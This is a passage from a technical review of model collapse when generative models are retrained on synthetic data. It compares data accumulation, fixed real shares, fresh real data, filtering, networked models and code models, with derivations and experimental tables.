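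Both constructions are artificial and depend on tiny changes in the weights causing huge changes in the distribution. Barzilai and Shamir think a counterexample without this property is unlikely. The constructions still disprove the claim that accumulating data always prevents collapse.

Kernel density estimation fails in a less contrived way. It places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves together, so a synthetic sample is an existing point plus random blur. If the blur has variance *h*², replacing the data each round adds *h*² to its variance. If the data accumulate instead, only the newest batch gets that round's extra blur, so round *t* adds about *h*²/*t*. After 1,000 rounds, the total added variance is about 7.5*h*² instead of 1,000*h*².

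That is a large improvement, but the sum of 1/*t* grows without bound. Kazdan and colleagues prove that if the width of the curves stays fixed, the loss eventually diverges when data accumulates. If the width shrinks at a suitable rate as the pool grows, the variance stays finite.

Unlike the random errors in linear regression, blur always widens the distribution, so its effects add up. Any bias repeated in every round could add up in the same way, for example if the generation method always discards unlikely wording. Accumulate would slow the resulting drift but might not stop it.

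### Keeping a constant share of real data

A developer can instead train every model on all the original data plus a fixed amount of text from the latest model, and discard the older synthetic text, so that the share of real data stays constant. Bertrand and colleagues study this rule when each model starts from the previous model's weights, and they assume that each round of training moves to the solution nearest those weights.

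Let *w*\* be the best weights that the model could learn from unlimited real data. With unlimited samples, *w*\* is a fixed point of the loop at any synthetic share below 1: a model that starts there stays there. The loop is locally stable if a model that starts slightly away from *w*\* moves back towards it. Bertrand and colleagues prove that this happens if

*s*/(1 − *s*) · (1 + *Lε*/*α*) < 1/2.

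Here *s*/(1 − *s*) is the number of synthetic samples per real one. The other symbols describe the model and the data:

- *ε* is the Wasserstein distance between the real distribution and the model's distribution at *w*\*, so it is zero if the model can match the real data perfectly.
- *α* measures how sharply the average log-probability of real data falls as the weights move away from *w*\*. (It is unrelated to the *α* in the counterexample above.)
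- *L* limits how much the curvature of the log-probability, as the weights change, can differ between two nearby data points.

If a model's best possible fit to the real data is worse, *ε* is larger and the condition allows less synthetic data. Even when *ε* is zero, there must be fewer than one synthetic sample for every two real ones, which means less than a third of the training data can be synthetic.

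If *q* is the left side of the condition, each round multiplies a small deviation from *w*\* by at most about *q*/(1 − *q*). With a perfect model class and one synthetic sample for every four real ones, *q* is 1/4, so the deviation shrinks to at most about a third each round. With one synthetic sample for every two real ones, the factor reaches 1 and the deviation is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

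The condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. It can be too strict, for example when the model estimates the mean of a Gaussian. With unlimited samples, the new mean is (1 − *s*) times the true mean plus *s* times the old mean, so each round multiplies the deviation from the true mean by *s*. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the deviation halves every round, although the theorem gives no guarantee for that mix.

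Bertrand and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples. Each round adds a new error, but the loop shrinks the errors from earlier rounds, so the weights stay near *w*\*. The proof assumes that a fit to enough samples lands close to the ideal weights, which they acknowledge is a relatively strong assumption. The theorem does not specify how close to *w*\* the first model has to start.

They tested the rule on image generators, starting from models already trained on real images. In each round, they added between zero and one synthetic image per real image, and they trained on the same number of images whatever the mixture. A diffusion model called EDM remained stable on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, even with one synthetic image per real image. On 70,000 photographs of faces, it was stable only with fewer than one synthetic image for every two real ones.

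The limit for faces matches the theorem's limit for a perfect model class, but this does not confirm the theorem, because Bertrand and colleagues did not measure *ε*, *L* or *α* for these models. Even the stable runs changed somewhat. In the EDM models, a score related to image quality fell over the rounds and one related to variety rose.

### When more data stop helping

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove that synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, even if only one in 1,000 examples is synthetic. This seems to contradict the results on accumulated data.

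Their analysis covers one round of linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic labels. The rule that produced the synthetic labels differs from the true rule, and *c*² is the expected squared difference between the two. When *n* is large compared with *d*, the error in *Strong Model Collapse* is approximately

*σ*²*d*/*n* + *s*²*c*².

The first term comes from the limited sample and shrinks as *n* grows. The second term arises because the synthetic labels pull the fit a fraction *s* of the way towards the wrong rule, and adding more data of the same mixture cannot remove it. The table shows an example with 100 input numbers, *σ*² = 1 and *c*² = 1, and gives the error in millionths.

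| Training examples | No synthetic data | 0.1% synthetic | 1% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 10,100 |
| 1 million | 100 | 101 | 200 |
| 100 million | 1 | 2 | 101 |

With 10,000 training examples, the synthetic data hardly matter. When 1% of the training data are synthetic, increasing the training set from 1 million to 100 million examples only halves the error, while with real data alone the error falls to a hundredth of its earlier value.

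This is consistent with the accumulate bound, which also allows a model to stop improving. After 100 fits, the pool contains 100*n* examples and the error is about 1.63*R*. If all of them were real and independent, the error would be about *R*/100, more than 160 times smaller. The loop therefore avoids collapse if "collapse" means that error grows without limit, but not if it means that synthetic data make additional training data less useful.

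Schaeffer and colleagues describe the accumulate guarantees as conceptually stronger because they hold even as the share of real data falls towards zero. But the two theories make different assumptions about the quality of the synthetic data. In the accumulate results, the synthetic data come from models trained on the original data, so if the developer starts with more real examples and adds equally large synthetic batches, those models improve and the upper limit on the error falls. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the synthetic labels stay equally wrong however large the training set becomes.

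Bertrand and colleagues can also allow a constant share of synthetic data because it comes from the current model, whose deviation from *w*\* shrinks over the rounds. A developer who collects web text written by other companies' models may be closer to the case that Dohmatob and colleagues study, since those models' errors do not shrink when the developer gathers more data.

Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on varying amounts of real and synthetic HelpSteer2 data. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the loss on real answers. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss, and removing all the synthetic data sometimes lowered it more than doubling the real data did.

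The benefit found with few real examples may not extend to a developer who has no other real data. Kazdan and colleagues generated the synthetic answers with a model already fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, so those answers could contain information from real examples outside the small training sets.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports large-scale experiments in which mixing rephrased web text with natural text could make the loss fall considerably faster, while textbook-style text often did harm even when most of the mixture was natural. In the regression formula, rephrased text would have a smaller *c*. These gains show that synthetic data need not harm a model at the scales tested, but they do not rule out an error floor that would appear only with much more data.

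## What a steady supply of new real data guarantees

Keeping the original data limits how much later models can deteriorate, but their only information about the real distribution still comes from that data. *From Collapse to Improvement* proves that if later data carry no new information about the real distribution, then for any estimate computed from them, some estimate computed from the original data alone is at least as accurate. The theorem covers many standard losses, including those for linear and logistic regression.

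New real data remove the limit on how much the models can improve, even when most of each batch is synthetic. How quickly they improve depends on the synthetic share *s* and on what the developer does with the old data.

### With unlimited samples

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works this out for a model that predicts the next token. Let *P*\* be the real probabilities of the next token in some context, and *P_t* the model's probabilities after *t* rounds. Hardt assumes unlimited samples and perfect training, so each new model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its training data. If the developer trains only on the newest batch, of which a share *s* comes from the latest model and the rest is real, then

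*P*_{*t*+1} = (1 − *s*)*P*\* + *sP_t*.

As with the mean of a Gaussian under a constant share of real data, each round multiplies the error by *s*, so

*P_t* − *P*\* = *s^t* · (*P*₀ − *P*\*).

Suppose a token's true probability in some context is 10% and the first model gives it 20%. With *s* = 0.9, the next two models give it 19% and 18.1%. The error halves about every seven rounds.

Pooling all the data makes this much slower. The latest model already matches the pool, so adding its samples does not change the pool's probabilities, and only the new real data do. If a round adds *r* real examples and brings the pool to *N*_{*t*+1} examples, then

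*P*_{*t*+1} − *P*\* = (1 − *r*/*N*_{*t*+1}) · (*P_t* − *P*\*).

With equal batches, *r*/*N*_{*t*+1} is roughly (1 − *s*)/*t*, and the product of these factors shrinks in proportion to *t*^−(1−*s*). At *s* = 0.9, the error shrinks in proportion to *t*^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many rounds. The table shows how much of the initial error remains if the first pool is the same size as each later batch.

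| Rounds | Newest batch only | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48% | 84% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 1,500 | Practically none | 50% |

The pool improves slowly because it keeps every copy of the first model's mistake, and each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool.

These formulas describe how a loop recovers from a flawed start. They leave out sampling error, which is the main cause of collapse in most of the theory so far. Including sampling error can reverse the comparison.

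### With finite samples

*From Collapse to Improvement* includes sampling error for a model that estimates token probabilities by counting. The developer again trains only on the newest batch, which always has *n* tokens. If *R_t* is the expected squared error after *t* rounds, then

*R_t* = *R*₀ + (1 − 1/*n*) · *s*² · *R*_{*t*−1}.

For large *n*, the error settles at about *R*₀/(1 − *s*²), where *R*₀ is the first model's error. This is about 1.3*R*₀ at *s* = 0.5 and 5.3*R*₀ at *s* = 0.9. Although every batch contains new real text, no later model is better on average than the first. If the batches grow without limit, the error goes to zero.

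Pooling lets the sampling errors of many rounds average out. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* studies this case for a Gaussian with any number of dimensions. The developer starts with real samples. Each later sample comes from the latest model with probability *s_t* and from the real distribution otherwise, and the developer fits the mean and covariance to the whole pool without knowing which samples are which. The fitted distribution converges to the real one if and only if

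Σ (1 − *s_t*) · *n_t*/*N*_{*t*+1} = ∞,

where *n_t* is the number of samples added in round *t* and *N*_{*t*+1} is the size of the pool afterwards. Each term is the share of the whole pool that consists of that round's new real data.

Hardt derives the same criterion for a pool. The number of new real examples, *r*, equals (1 − *s_t*)*n_t*, and the product of the factors 1 − *r*/*N*_{*t*+1} goes to zero exactly when the sum of the *r*/*N*_{*t*+1} is infinite. One result is derived for token probabilities with unlimited samples, and the other for Gaussians with finite samples.

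Any constant synthetic share below 1 meets the criterion. With equal batches, the terms shrink like 1/*t*, and their sum grows without limit. The real share can even fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough:

| New real share in round *t*, roughly | Newest batch only, unlimited samples | All data pooled, equal batches |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | Converges | Converges |
| 1/log *t* | Converges | Converges |
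| 1/√*t* | Converges | Stops short |
| 1/*t* | Converges | Stops short |
| 1/*t*² | Stops short | Stops short |

Simulations in *From Collapse to Improvement* are consistent with the row for 1/*t*. The counting model did not converge to the truth when it kept all its earlier data and batch sizes grew like *t*² or *t*³. The paper's theorem guarantees convergence if the model discards that data and batch sizes grow like *t*².

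The paper also reports an experiment with a small GPT-2 model trained on film plots from Wikipedia. Perplexity on held-out plots rose sharply when the training data were purely synthetic, and stayed fairly stable when synthetic plots accumulated alongside the original ones. It fell in one run, apparently the one that added a fixed share of new real plots every round. Which run this was is uncertain because the paper labels the runs inconsistently, and it also gives the share as both a quarter and three quarters.

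### How slow convergence can be

A guarantee about infinitely many rounds is of little use if the improvement is too slow. For a pool of *N* samples built from equal batches, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* calculates how fast the squared error of the estimated mean falls.

| Synthetic share | Squared error falls like | Growth of the pool needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
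| Below 0.5 | 1/*N* | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1/*N*^0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 1/*N*^0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.99 | 1/*N*^0.02 | About 10¹⁵ times |

In general, the rate is 1/*N*^(2(1−*s*)) when *s* is above one half and (log *N*)/*N* when it is exactly one half. Hardt's formula helps explain the change. Errors inherited from earlier models shrink like *N*^−(1−*s*), so their squares shrink like *N*^−2(1−*s*), while squared sampling error shrinks like 1/*N*. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the inherited error shrinks faster than the sampling error, and the loop learns at the same rate as it would from real data, though with a larger constant. When more than half is synthetic, the inherited error shrinks more slowly and determines the rate. The factor of 32 also matches Hardt's factor of about 1,000, because halving an error means halving its square twice, and 32 × 32 = 1,024.

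Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that the change at one half occurs for the mean of almost any distribution, not just Gaussians, provided that every round has the same amount of sampling noise.

When the synthetic share *s* is high, the error can rise before it falls. In simulations that began with 20 real samples and added 10 mixed samples per round, this happened whenever *s* was above about 0.65. The squared error of the mean rose by 25% at *s* = 0.9 and by 62% at *s* = 0.99. The theory guarantees that the rise ends by the time the pool holds 110 samples for *s* = 0.9 and 1,010 samples for *s* = 0.99. An evaluator who stopped during the rise would see only deterioration, even though the loop eventually converges.

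### A test with an image generator

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* tests these predictions on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 5,000 real photographs, then added 5,000 images in each of eight rounds, mixing generated images with photographs new to the model. They measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to held-out photographs, which suits the theory because the FID also compares fitted Gaussians.

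| Synthetic share | FID, 5,000 images | FID, 15,000 images | FID, 45,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| 0.75 | 33.8 | 27.0 | Above 27 |
| 1 | 33.8 | | 39.7 |

Much of this fits the theory. Every series that received new photographs stayed better than the first model, and the purely synthetic series got worse by smaller and smaller amounts. With a share of 0.25, the FID stayed about 3 to 4 points above the all-real series, as expected if synthetic data change the constant but not the rate.

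The series with a share of 0.75 departs from the theory. Its distance was no smaller with 45,000 images than with 15,000, although a rate of 1/*N*^0.5 would have cut it by about 40%. The paper suggests that the simple model and training method could be responsible. From the fourth model on in this series, the researchers also started from the previous model's weights with a lower learning rate, whereas in the other series they trained every model from scratch. They ran each series only once, so the experiment cannot separate any effect of the synthetic share from that of the training.

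### What it is worth to tell real data apart

If the developer could identify and discard every synthetic sample in a pool, the effective sample size would improve by at most a constant factor when the synthetic share *s* is below one half. Above one half, the gain would grow like *N*^(2*s*−1). In the Gaussian simulations, a pool of a million samples at *s* = 0.9 contained about 100,000 real ones, but the estimate of the mean was only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. The pattern was similar in the image experiment, where dropping the generated images would have improved the final FID by about 3 points at a share of 0.25 and by more than 13 at 0.75.

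Real detectors make mistakes. Suppose that a filter wrongly discards a fraction *e*₁ of the real data and wrongly keeps a fraction *e*₂ of the synthetic data. According to *From Collapse to Improvement*, the real share of what remains is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *e*₁) / [(1 − *s*)(1 − *e*₁) + *s* · *e*₂].

A filter that discards 10% of the real data and keeps 20% of the synthetic data lowers the synthetic share from 0.9 to 0.67. If the filter's mistakes do not depend on what the samples contain, halving the squared error then takes about 2.8 times as much data instead of 32 times. But the filter becomes less useful as the model improves. Even the best filter's two error rates satisfy *e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ 1 − *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance between the model and the real distribution, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. When the model is nearly perfect,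 *d* is close to zero, and the best filter does little better than guessing.

If a developer cannot keep old real data, samples from the latest model can stand in for it, as in generative replay. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, ask how heavily to weight the new real data in this case. Each round has *n* new real samples and *m* samples from the latest model, and the new estimate of a mean is *w* times the real average plus 1 − *w* times the synthetic average. If the data have a variance of 1, the expected squared error *V* settles where

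*V* = *w*²/*n* + (1 − *w*)²(*V* + 1/*m*).

Writing *k* for *n*/*m*, the weight that minimises *V* is

*w* = [√(*k*² + 4*k*) − *k*]/2.

With equal numbers of real and synthetic samples, the best weight is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The table compares the best weight with weighting every sample equally. Errors are relative to an estimate from the newest real batch alone.

| Synthetic share | Real weight if all samples count equally | Resulting error | Best real weight | Resulting error |
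|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Weighting hardly affects the error at a share of 0.5, but makes it about five times smaller at 0.99. He and colleagues prove that, with 100 synthetic samples per round, the expected squared error of the covariance grows without limit if the weight on real data is below about 1%, even though the error of the mean stays finite.

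With any constant weight, the error eventually stops falling, because the old real data are gone and the model's samples preserve only part of their information. If the developer chooses the weight to suit a planned number of rounds *T* and generates enough synthetic data, the error can fall almost as fast as if all the real data had been kept, roughly as (log *T*)/(*nT*) instead of 1/(*nT*).

A developer who keeps all the data but cannot recognise synthetic samples may still know when each batch arrived. Amin and colleagues prove that, for *s* close enough to 1, giving the first, fully real batch more weight than the later ones works better than weighting them all equally. They do not calculate how close *s* must be.

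### When real data cannot outvote the model

Every real data point affects an average, however few there are, but real data may not affect the result of a method that selects a single answer until they are in the majority.

Amin and colleagues show this with classifiers that label each input 0 or 1. In every round, *n* new inputs arrive. Each gets its true label with probability 1 − *s* and the latest classifier's label otherwise. They then choose the next classifier by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a standard method that picks the one with the fewest mistakes on the whole pool.

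In their example, one kind of input appears with probability only 1/*n*, so for large *n* there is about a 37% chance that the first batch contains none. The first classifier then has to guess the input's label. If the guess is wrong, each later appearance of this input gets the wrong label with probability *s*, and ERM keeps the wrong answer as long as the wrong labels outnumber the right ones. With each appearance, the wrong labels' lead rises by one with probability *s* and otherwise falls by one. If *s* is above one half, the chance that the wrong labels take the lead at once and never lose it is 2*s* − 1, or 80% at *s* = 0.9.

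The expected error therefore stays above (2*s* − 1)/(8*n*) in the long run. With 100 inputs per round and *s* = 0.9, this bound is only 0.1%, but running more rounds does not remove it.

Hardt's guarantee avoids this problem because it assumes that the model generates each answer as often as its probabilities indicate. Suppose a model assigns 100% probability to a wrong answer, *s* is 0.9, and each round uses only the newest batch. If the model samples its answers, the probability of the wrong one falls to 90%, 81% and 73% over three rounds. If the software always outputs the most likely answer, 90% of the training answers are wrong in every round, and the model never recovers. A steady supply of real data therefore offers less protection to training loops that use beam search or a very low temperature.

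Amin and colleagues also construct two methods that succeed at any *s* below 1. One occasionally replaces the classifier with random guessing. At *s* = 0.9, the labels collected in the next round are then right 55% of the time, so the majority is right and ordinary learning from noisy labels works. The drawback is that users sometimes get random answers.

The other method compares each new label with the answer the latest classifier would have given. A label that disagrees must be real, so the method can use the disagreements to learn where the classifier is wrong. Its error falls roughly like 1/√((1 − *s*)*nt*). Both methods assume that real labels are never wrong, and both ignore computing time. Comparing labels also requires the classifier to always give the same answer to the same input, which a language model that samples its text does not do.

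### Several models that train on one another

A developer's synthetic data may come from competitors' models whose training data are unknown. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent these dependencies as a network, with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on its output. They call a source stable if it is real data or a model that nobody updates, and unstable if it keeps being updated and no stable source reaches it, directly or through other models.

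The paper defines a model as collapsing if its error, divided by the error it would have had with the same amount of real data, has no upper limit as the rounds continue. It proves that the models that collapse are exactly the unstable ones and those that draw on an unstable one, directly or indirectly. The proof gives exact conditions for linear regression and large-sample results for a wide range of other models. It assumes that every source keeps supplying at least a fixed share of the data and, for linear regression, that the batches do not grow too fast.

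In one example, three models train only on one another's output. A fourth trains on real data and on the output of one of the three, and it collapses even if nearly all its data are real. This happens because the closed group's error grows without limit, so any fixed fraction of it does too. In linear regression, a model that takes 1% of its data from the group picks up about 1% of the group's error, or one ten-thousandth of its squared error. The group's squared error would have to reach 10,000 times that of a fit to real data before the part passed on matched the fourth model's own sampling error. The theorem guarantees the collapse, but it could take far longer than any developer would run the loop.

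A model that never sees real data directly does not collapse if all its training data traces back only to stable sources. Even a frozen model can be the stable source that keeps several others from collapsing. In another example, letting the frozen model learn from one of the others makes all five models collapse.

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the local stability condition of Bertrand and colleagues to networks in which each model keeps its own real data, which can differ between models. Each model *i* has an amplification factor *β_i*, which measures how strongly a change in its sources alters the model after retraining, and *w_ij* is the share of its synthetic data that comes from model *j*. A fixed point is locally stable if all eigenvalues of the matrix with entries *β_i* · *w_ij* are smaller than 1 in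 absolute value. A disturbance can travel around a closed loop in the network and return to where it started, so the condition fails if the entries along any such loop multiply to 1 or more.

Models in a stable network can still drift away from the data they were meant to learn. Suppose two models each estimate an average from unlimited samples. The real average is 0 for one and 1 for the other, and each model takes a share *s* of its data from the other. Their estimates settle at *s*/(1 + *s*) and 1/(1 + *s*). With *s* = 0.5, the estimates are 1/3 and 2/3, so the gap between them is a third of the true difference. Wei and colleagues prove a general upper limit on how different the models can remain, which depends on the network and how much synthetic data they exchange. Checking only whether the models had stopped changing would miss this loss of variety.

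### When the real data respond to the model

All these guarantees assume that the models don't affect the real distribution, but people react to models. If a video site recommends the videos that its model expects people to watch longest, those videos will get more viewing time because they were recommended. Researchers call this performative prediction. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has influenced leaves it unchanged. Earlier convergence results mostly required the model's influence to be weak.

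Hardt's more general analysis splits the outcome into a stable signal *f*\*, such as the quality of each video, and the influence of the current prediction *f_t*. If the average outcome is *af*\* + *bf_t*, retraining by least squares gives

*f*_{*t*+1} = *af*\* + *bf_t*.

The mixture of real and synthetic text follows the same pattern, with *a* = 1 − *s* and *b* = *s*. For *b* between −1 and 1, the predictions converge to *af*\*/(1 − *b*). In the text case, this limit equals the truth, *f*\*. In general, the model recovers only the direction of *f*\*, and the scale can be wrong. For example, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.95, the predictions converge to twice each video's true quality, which still ranks the videos correctly.

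If *b* is 1 or more, the predictions do not settle. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make them settle by dividing each update by 1 + *δ*, where *δ* is the strength of the penalty. With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 2 and *δ* = 3, the distance to the fixed point halves every round. The predictions settle at 5% of each video's quality, so they again rank the videos in the right order.

The ranking is reliable only if the model influences all items equally. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and another 0.8, with *a* = 0.1 for both. Recommendations affect the better video less (*b* = 0.5) than the worse one (*b* = 0.9). Without a penalty, the predictions converge to 0.2 and 0.8, so the worse video ranks higher. Retraining has reached a stable point and real viewers provide new data every round, but those data reflect the recommendations as well as the quality of the videos.

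## How selecting generated data changes the outcome

Most of the results so far assume that everything the model generates goes into the next training set. Developers often train only on selected outputs, which they choose by running generated programs, checking maths answers against an answer key, or asking people which of two pictures they prefer. Selection can make a model improve over repeated updates when it would otherwise degrade, because it adds information that the model lacks. It can also narrow the model in a new way, because each update moves the model towards whatever the selection favours.

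### What a filter does to the share of correct answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A filter keeps 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so the training set contains 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones, and 87% of it is correct. In general, a filter that keeps a fraction *φ* of right answers and *ψ* of wrong ones multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *φ*/*ψ*. In this example the ratio is 4.5, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 6.75. The same calculation applies to a filter that separates real from synthetic data.

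| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Correct share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Imperfect | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| Lax | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Misleading | 60% | 80% | 53% |

The misleading filter leaves the data worse than no filter would. A judge that scores long, confident answers highly could have this effect if the model's wrong answers tend to be long.

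Even a perfect filter changes which questions the training set covers. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. The filter keeps 450 answers to easy questions and 150 to hard ones, so hard questions fall from half of the data to a quarter.

### How good the filter has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated when training on filtered answers succeeds. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that chooses between two labels. It trains on unlimited examples that another model labelled, with an error rate of *p*, and that a filter then screened. The new classifier matches the best possible one on every input if

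*p* < 1/(1 + *ψ*/*φ*),

and gives the opposite answer on every input if *p* is above this limit. The condition means that right labels outnumber wrong ones among the examples that pass. With no filter, the limit is 50%. With the imperfect filter in the table it is 82%, so the generator could be wrong four times out of five and still train a perfect successor. With the misleading filter it is 43%.

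The all-or-nothing outcome depends on unlimited data. In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found that a weak filter worked best with about 10,000 selected examples and did worse with more. The extra examples reduced random error, but the model also learned the filter's mistakes more precisely.

They then trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on a task with exact answers, computing the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. After training on 200,000 examples, the model's single best guess was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. The model could often produce an answer this accurate but not identify it. When it generated 50 candidates by beam search, at least one was within 1% for 60% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was within 1% for only 19%.

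A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered guesses did worse than the generator, while one trained on perfectly filtered guesses was nearly twice as accurate as the generator. Feng and colleagues also tested imperfect filters that kept every accurate guess and a random fraction of the inaccurate ones. The new model overtook the generator once the filter discarded roughly half of the inaccurate guesses. The formula would require more filtering here, discarding at least three quarters of the inaccurate guesses for a generator that is wrong 80% of the time. But it assumes only two possible labels, and wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another in many ways.

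A stronger model can be worse than a weaker one at selecting training data. In an experiment on news summaries, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a data set and had it summarise all the articles. They selected summaries in several ways and trained Llama 2 again on each selection. Choosing the summaries whose wording best matched the human ones gave the best results. Choosing those to which Llama 3 assigned the highest probability did about as well as choosing at random, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2. Selecting by Llama 2's own probabilities worked better and produced a model that outperformed the one that generated the summaries.

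That last result does not necessarily contradict the idea that a filter must add outside information. The generator had learned from only an eighth of the articles, so the selected set included human-written articles that were new to it. Feng and colleagues also suggest that self-selection picks examples that are easy to learn. In the eigenvalue task, where the model chose among its own answers to the same problem, self-selection did not help.

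### Filtering over many rounds

A correct-answer filter has nothing to keep when the model never solves a problem. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, add a second source of answers for those cases. In each round of their procedure:

1. the latest model answers every prompt *k* times;
2. a check keeps a correct answer for each prompt that has one;
3. an outside source, such as a group of human annotators, answers the remaining prompts, and at least a fraction *β* of its answers are right;
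4. the developer adds both sets of answers to all the earlier data and trains the next model.

Nobody checks the outside answers before training, so most of them can be wrong. Let *α* be the total weight that they receive in each round, on a scale where each checked answer has a weight of 1. Amin and colleagues prove that the model answers at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of the prompts correctly, with probability at least 1 − 1/*T*, after *T* rounds if

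*T* ≥ log(2/*ε*)/*β* + 2*α*/(*βε*) + 1

and *k* is at least (2 log *T* + log of the number of prompts)/*β*. If only 10% of the outside answers are right and the target is 95% accuracy, setting *α* to 0.05 gives 58 rounds. With 7,000 prompts, the model would have to answer each one about 170 times per round.

The proof works because the set of unsolved prompts shrinks by at least a fraction *β* each round while the total weight on outside answers stays the same, so the weight on each remaining prompt grows. When a right answer arrives, it outweighs the earlier wrong ones enough for the next model to produce it at least occasionally. It then passes the check and enters the data again in every later round.

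The theorem assumes that the check is always correct and that the model exactly reproduces the answer frequencies in its training data. It also assumes that the outside source maintains its success rate as the easy prompts disappear, which could be difficult for human annotators. The guarantee covers only the prompts used in training.

Amin and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B for five rounds, carrying the weights over from each round to the next. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The outside source was the original Gemma model, which had a fixed number of attempts at the unsolved problems. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

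| Training | Maths | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| Five rounds, no filter | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Five rounds, correct answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Five rounds, correct answers plus outside answers to unsolved problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Same, but with outside answers to random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

The model got worse at both maths and Python when its generated data wasn't filtered. With filtering, it did as well in maths as with human-written solutions, although the model had written every solution and humans supplied only the answer key. Concentrating on unsolved problems helped a little more in maths. In Python, the filtered methods did about equally well, perhaps because there were only 374 training problems.

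### Code models that train on their own code

Much of the code that models write is hard or impossible to check for correctness. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared filters that are easier to apply. In each of five rounds, a code model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. One filter accepted any Python program that compiled. Another rejected short or repetitive programs. Two others ranked programs using the model itself. One of these kept the quarter of programs that were most predictable to the model, and the other kept the quarter for which the model gave the word "good" the highest probability relative to "bad".

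The table shows the share of attempts that passed all the tests in HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python functions. The last column uses the better of the two self-review gates for each model.

| Model | Start | No gate | Compile gate | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion weights | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
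| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting score under every gate. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires verification from outside the model, but their comparison gives this only mixed support. Self-review produced the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, a stricter version of the Python tasks above, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no gate than with any gate in the table.

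The gates probably helped so little because none of them checked whether a program did what the prompt asked. Suppose that 20% of generated programs are correct and all of those compile, but 85% of the incorrect ones compile too. Keeping only the programs that compile would then raise the share of correct programs from 20% to only about 23%.

The paper's execution figures also overstate how many programs run, because they count programs that stop when a library is missing as passing. In a sample of 500 programs from the tenth round of a longer run with the compile gate, 89% passed by that count, but only 11% ran without an error. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile gate raised the share of accepted programs that passed this loose test from 33% to 90%, while self-review left it at 32%. Yet the model kept 32% of its original HumanEval score with self-review and only 23% with the compile gate. On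 MBPP, it kept 12% with self-review and 21% with the compile gate.

In a separate comparison, a model kept 36% of its starting score after five rounds with no gate and 25% with a gate based on execution. Adding 5% fresh, verified code to the gated data lowered the figure to 18%. These differences may be partly noise. When Song and colleagues reversed a fifth of one gate's decisions, the final HumanEval score was slightly higher than when the gate was left unchanged.

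They also prove that self-review stops working if the model accepts everything it is likely to write with the same probability, because *φ* then equals *ψ* and the filter leaves the odds unchanged. In the experiment, however, the two self-review gates always ranked programs and kept roughly the top quarter, so the danger was that the ranking would get worse, not that the reviewer would approve everything.

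The contrast with the maths and Python results of Amin and colleagues suggests that checking correctness matters, but it does not isolate the effect of checking because training length also differed. Amin and colleagues trained for only 30 steps per round on the Python tasks, a hundredth as many as Song and colleagues. Separating the effect of checking from that of training length would require the usual control, an equally long run on human-written programs. In continual pretraining, Minchev and colleagues found that selection helped but was not a complete remedy.

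### Strong skills grow and weak ones shrink

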